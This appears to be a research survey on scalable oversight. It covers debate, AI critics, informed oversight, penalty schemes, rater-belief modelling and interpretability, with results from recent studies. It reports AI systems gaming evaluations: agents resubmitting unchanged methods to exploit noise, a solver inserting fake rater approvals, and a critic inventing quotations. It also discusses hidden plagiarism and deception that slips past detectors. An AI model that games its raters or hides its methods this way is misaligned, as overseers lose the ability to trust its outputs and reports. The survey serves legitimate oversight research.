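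A conclusion can be wrong even if each piece of research behind it is sound. Suppose ten papers suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false, the chance that all ten are mistaken is at least 5%. A rater who carefully checked each paper on its own could miss this shared risk.

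Human research has the same problem. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in AI research. AI systems may produce too much work for people to check, share errors if they are trained on similar data, and make mistakes that human reviewers have not learned to look for. One of their examples is an AI researcher that names the file for a hidden-goals test "scheming_test.py", which could let the system under test work out that it is being tested.

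The paper makes an argument about what could happen and doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many mistakes by current systems are relatively easy to catch. They suggest measuring the problem with tasks that only experts can judge, or with finished research projects whose results the AI system hasn't seen.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful account

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks there is a real chance of getting useful and trustworthy research from AI systems. He is aiming for a system about as good as the best human researchers. People already judge research at that level when they read their colleagues' work, so judging the system's research is less daunting than judging a superintelligence's.

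He also divides research by how people can judge it:

- In "number go up" research, a score shows whether something improved.
- In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but the interpretations make predictions that further experiments can test.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and never get to see the answer.

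Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. He is much less confident that people can judge conceptual research. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. For example, AI researchers could run large numbers of experiments on which forms of assistance help raters most. They could also study how the AI systems work, so that people have grounds to trust the process behind a piece of research when they can't fully judge the result. He also expects commercial incentives to help, since companies that want AI systems to do biology or product design face similar problems.

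Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that any case for trusting the first AI systems that do research would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of the risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much conceptual help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think people are unreliable at this step, so giving AI only the experiments wouldn't make the conclusion safe to rely on. Carlsmith's plan looks stronger if the early AI systems can do little damage when the assessment is wrong, since people could then learn from the mistake.

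### Two experiments with AI researchers

Two studies from 2026 gave research to AI agents based on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very different results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but weren't yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate computing power for experiments to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and gave one 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

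The agents handled all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was much worse. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. The author who reviewed that paper called this "a huge leap". A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, had many of the same problems.

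The agents also had AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and didn't start again with a better approach. This is weak evidence that finding faults is easier than doing good research, at least for this model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

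The human verdicts have a similar limitation. The original authors had spent months on the same questions and written their own papers, so the study doesn't show that people can judge research they couldn't do. They also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Bad papers are also easier to judge than borderline ones. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

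In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults of language models that existing tests can measure, including flattery, deception and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and checked how much its test scores improved.

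The score was a geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method had to make progress on all of them to score above 0. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and made no progress on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test.

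After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had also beaten ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise the score. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

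The presence of a score may not explain why the same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, because the studies also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many small ideas and keep the best, while each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to turn a single project into a publishable paper. The human competitors spent hours on an idea in the first study and months on a paper in the second.

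Using scores also requires judgment. Chen and colleagues had to decide which tests measured deception or flattery well before the agents began, and an agent could improve every score while missing a kind of deception that none of the tests covered. They warn, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. A developer who asked AI agents to design the tests as well would have to judge, without a score to settle it, whether the new tests measured the right thing.

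## Giving the rater more to go on

In many of the earlier examples, the system had information that the rater lacked, such as which novel a story came from or how a drug had done in mice. Informed oversight is the problem of getting the rater enough of that information to rate correctly. Christiano's goal was a system that does as well as it can, as measured by the true quality U. For that, the rater needs all the relevant information the system has, but no more. If a cancer plan has a fatal flaw that neither of them could have known about, the plan will still fail, but the system will have done as well as it could with the information available.

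### Asking the system for a report

The simplest remedy is to have the system write a report z along with its output y, listing the sources it used and how it used them. Training then rewards

B + λ·Info

where Info measures how much the report tells the rater about the output, and λ sets how much that counts.

Christiano considered this idea and saw that the two terms can pull against each other, since a rater who learns that a story is a copy will mark it down. Suppose the system has three options, with these invented scores:

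| Option | Rating B | Info | Reward at λ = 0.2 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Hidden copying | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Admitted copying | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.10 |

The system copies without disclosing it when λ is small, and copies and discloses it once λ passes 0.875. No value of λ makes original work the best strategy, because an original writer reports as little as a copier who hides the source, and the original story's rating is 0.3 lower.

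William Saunders proposed a way around this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017). The rater scores the story before reading its report, using what they learned from earlier reports, and Info counts only what is new. With λ = 1, the first time the system copies a story and admits it in the report, it gets 0.9 for the story and 0.9 for the report. When it tries the same trick again, the rater recognises it, so the story gets 0.2, the report gets almost nothing, and original work scores higher.

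For this to work, each report has to teach the rater something general. Learning that one story came from a forgotten novel doesn't help the rater judge the next one, which may come from any of ten million other texts. The report would have to reveal something like the rewriting scheme the system uses on all of them. Saunders also points out that the system gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, so it has few chances to learn to explain itself well. It may also learn a trick long before it can explain it, and until then nobody can tell that anything is wrong.

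Reports could help in the same way with a plan that leaves out a failed mouse experiment, but not with a flaw that the system hasn't detected. They help least against manipulation, because the report itself can mislead the rater. For example, a system could disclose a small fault in its plan so that the rater trusts the rest.

### Rare checks with large penalties

A second proposal, in Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, doesn't depend on the system's honesty. The rater uses a check that has some chance, however small, of finding copying, and the penalty for getting caught is inversely proportional to that chance. Saunders takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain.

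In the table above, hidden copying gains 0.3 over original work. If a check catches 1 copy in 1,000, the penalty has to be about 300 to cancel that gain. The spot check of 1,000 random texts described earlier catches only 1 copy in 10,000, so the penalty would have to be about 3,000.

On average, deducting 300 for 1 copy in 1,000 gives the same incentive as catching every copy and deducting 0.3. Very thorough checks are therefore affordable, because so few are needed. Carrying out a research idea cost about $2,660 in Si and colleagues' study, so doing this for one idea in 1,000 would add an average of $2.66 per idea rated.

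The proposal assumes that at least one of the possible checks can expose the offence, which is not true if the system copied a story from a private archive. It also assumes that the system understands how the new reward works.

Even then, Saunders expects side effects when the system is unsure what counts as copying. A system choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post might pick the blog post, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that it could repeat one of them by accident. It would also lean towards outputs whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect. Saunders shows that a developer who knew the exact chance of detection could correct for this, but admits that nobody would know it and suggests using a low estimate instead.

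A commenter raised the more basic objection that a system trained by trial and error can learn only from penalties it receives. With a penalty of 400, hidden copying earns about 0.5 on average, less than original work. But there is a 90% chance that the first 100 copied stories all escape detection, and until one is caught, copying seems to earn 0.9. The commenter's rule of thumb is that the number of examples needed equals the variance of the reward divided by the square of the accuracy wanted. By that rule, estimating the average to within 0.1 would take about 16,000 copied stories. If checks caught 1 copy in 10, a penalty of 4 would give the same average, and about 140 copies would be enough.

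Saunders replied that a system able to calculate expected values wouldn't need to experience the penalty. The commenter answered that this assumes a designer can write the penalty into the system's goals, but such systems learn their goals through training. Saunders then suggested showing the system made-up cases of plagiarism with the penalty attached, though it might learn to avoid only the kinds of copying in those cases. Finally, he suggested a system that estimates the rating and the chance of getting caught separately, and can request information during training about what a check would find. He didn't have an exact design and hoped to test the idea on a small model.

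For plans and manipulative outputs, Saunders offers a wider rule that forbids any output if some explanation would show that it is worse than it first appeared. Such an explanation is hard to find. A random search through all possible texts would produce mostly nonsense, and Saunders notes that it might also produce texts that convince the rater a good output is forbidden.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads a task and an output and describes the output's faults. A person then reads the critic's comments and rates the output. As in Leike's example of the 50 reported bugs, the person only has to check each fault, which is usually easier than finding it.

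Saunders later worked on critics at OpenAI. In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story is set in a video game. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

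Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising them. Less encouragingly, the models' critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell whether a summary was flawed, so a model may detect a flaw without pointing it out.

OpenAI tried the same idea on code two years later. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of it. They also recorded whether each critique had invented any bugs, since a critique can identify a serious bug and also report another that doesn't exist. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the critic model did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

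Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which kinds of help make human and AI raters together more accurate than either alone. The raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine got 87.7% right, while a majority vote of human raters got 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

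The researchers then gave the raters ten versions of an AI assistant. When it showed only search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the raters were given the same 280 sentences as before, they now got about 85% of them right. When the assistant also showed its verdict, confidence and reasoning, the raters relied on it too much and followed it when it was wrong. As they became more practised, the quotations stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

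These results suggest that a critic should give the rater something to check. For a copied story, that would be the name of the source and the matching passages. Since language models can usually recognise plagiarism when given both texts, the critic would help mostly by finding the source. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both write and criticise, so that the critic could detect any mistake that the writer could. Such a critic would also have memorised the same books as the writer.

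A critic could also help raters spot some flaws in plans. It might have pointed out to Si and colleagues' first reviewers that one proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, or that another needed too much computing power. It would have had more trouble judging whether a proposed method would work. And if the critic is rewarded for convincing the rater, it has as much incentive to mislead them as the writer does.

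### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed keeping critics honest by giving them an opponent. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers in front of a rater, and each is rewarded for winning. In a common version, one system writes an answer and the other criticises it. If a share r of the rater's votes goes to the writer, the writer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. The writer therefore loses reward for any flaw the critic can expose, but may be able to rebut a false accusation. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

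*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from debate experiments up to 2024. Short debates in 2022 didn't make raters more accurate on questions about long passages. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the rater couldn't. When the rater had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the rater answer alone. Some of the early gains may therefore have come more from quoted evidence than from argument. Debate would still be useful for detecting plagiarism, because the rater lacks evidence there.

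*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a rater who can already see everything. A weaker AI model rated a stronger one's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the rater's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only the writer's defence. Accuracy was measured by giving equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones.

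In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the rater at telling right answers from wrong ones, and after seeing its critique, the rater checked much less and tended to summarise the critique. Further rounds of argument added nothing in any pair, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

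### Training with a critic

Those studies used models without training them further. Training a system on the ratings that come out of a debate is a harder test, because training reinforces whatever fools the rater. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote solutions, a weaker Gemini model rated them, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

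Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the rater by adding text that imitated the rater's comments, as if the rater had already approved the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text like this. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps.

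The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a system trained on the true answers. The gain was small, but accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. That matters more for work with no answer key, where a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also caused problems. In early trials it wrote at great length and won almost every time because the rater was biased towards long texts, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Because it was rewarded for winning, it learned to quibble with correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them. With a deliberately weakened rater, it invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the rater often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the ratings more reliable, but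 the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will teach the critic to exploit the rater unless developers restrict it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false criticisms.

### Debates in front of people

Most of these raters were AI models, but Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and that statement was correct half the time. Accuracy in this group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

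The starting figures are low because the researchers deliberately included about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference between their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. When several people's answers were combined, weighted by their confidence, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again brought no further improvement.

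For AI raters, the effect of debate depended on the model. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this could be chance. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, it fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, as the debates led it to abandon many correct answers. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human raters, but doubt that developers can safely replace the people with weaker models, which would make debate cheaper to use in training.

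### Work with no known answer

All the gains above are on questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure a gain. Both Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether debate helps on other questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, where a study can measure which side persuades the rater but not whether the rater ends up nearer the truth.

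A debate between two critics could help a rater judge whether a story contradicts itself, since the critics can point to the lines in question. If they debate whether the ending is moving, the rater may simply side with the better speaker. Plans fall between these two cases. A debate could bring out a drug's known side effects, but neither debater can cite trial results if no trial has been run.

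Another approach is to have the AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them narrow a disagreement to smaller points that a weak rater can check. This might suit plans, where a dispute about whether a treatment will work sometimes depends on whether a particular experiment used the right dose. It helps the rater less when the systems share a mistaken belief, because they then have no disagreement to resolve.

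Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can mislead the rater about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it. For example, one debater might report that a drug shrank tumours in 30% of mice and the other that it failed in 70%. Both statements accurately describe the same result, but they leave different impressions, which may carry over to the next plan the rater reads. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a more direct defence against manipulation, in which a separate "warden" AI follows a person's conversation with another AI and helps them resist persuasion, though the person then has to trust the warden.

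### Working out what the rater believed

The remedies so far try to improve the rating, but a developer could also accept a mistaken rating and interpret it using what the rater believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding an object but was only hovering in front of it. If the developer knows that they thought the hand was holding the object, the raters' high scores are good evidence that they want the object held. Training can then reward holding instead of hovering.

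Their theory describes each output by its features, such as how scary a story is. The rater believes that each feature is present to some degree, and the rating is the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by how much the rater likes the feature. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. Write r, n, s and m for how much she likes rule-breaking, stories told out of order, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings give four equations:

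- r + m = −3
- n + m = 1
- s + m = 0
- 3n + 2m = 4

The only solution is r = −2, n = 2, s = 1 and m = −1. Alice likes scary stories told out of order and dislikes moral lessons, and the developer can use this to predict her ratings of new stories.

The method fails when raters never notice a feature. In another example, a rater scores several pieces of code and overlooks the only security hole. The scores then contain no information about how much the rater dislikes security holes, so a reward function that favours them would fit the data just as well. Adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice a hole solves the problem, as long as the developer knows which holes the rater noticed.

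The same reasoning could apply to copied stories. Suppose a rater gives a 9 to a copy without recognising it and a 2 to an equally well-written copy that they do recognise. A developer who knows this can infer that the rater takes off 7 points for copying and correct the first score to 2. But the developer has to know that the first story was a copy, which is hard to discover.

Plans raise a similar difficulty, because many of Si and colleagues' first reviewers assumed that the proposed method would work. A developer could treat their scores as ratings of how good the plan would be if it worked, then multiply by a separate estimate of its chances, but somebody would still have to make that estimate. Flattery may be harder to correct for, because a compliment can raise a story's rating without giving the rater any false belief about the story.

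Lang and Forré note that the basic method requires the developer to know which features matter, how strongly each output has them, and how strongly the rater believes it has them. Quality must also be a weighted sum of features, which is a poor description of a plot in which one dull scene makes the ending work. They show that a less exact model of the rater is enough if it can represent everything the true model could, and suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical and includes no tests on real raters.

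### Reading the system's own computation

Christiano hoped that a rater more intelligent than the system could look directly at how the system produced its output. In the oracle model of plagiarism, this would solve the problem because the rater would see which number the system sent to the library. When a system searches the web while writing, a developer can get much the same evidence by logging the pages it opens.

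A log doesn't help if the system memorised the book during training, because there is no request to record. The evidence would then be somewhere in the model's internal activity, which is a huge quantity of unlabelled numbers. In an early discussion of *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, a commenter thought that even a copy of the system's network wouldn't give useful oversight without further advances in making such networks understandable.

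Lang and Forré have since described sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Knowing that a feature for lighthouses or secrecy is active may help a rater understand what the model is representing, but the rater still won't know which novel a particular scene draws on. Tools for detecting deception have also had mixed results. Wen and colleagues' detector failed on the models they had trained with ratings.

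*Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a newer idea, which is to have AI systems do the reading. An enthusiastic commenter names two problems that still need work. One is how to train these assistants when people can't easily check their findings, as with a trick that fools expert programmers. The other is whether the assistants will stay reliable under optimisation. If a developer deducts reward whenever an assistant finds signs of deception, training favours outputs without those signs, including deceptive ones that the assistant misses.

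A system that has learned to put a statistic in every plan may never have considered what the raters would believe. In that case, someone who could read its computation perfectly would find no intention to mislead, and would still have to check whether the statistics were true.
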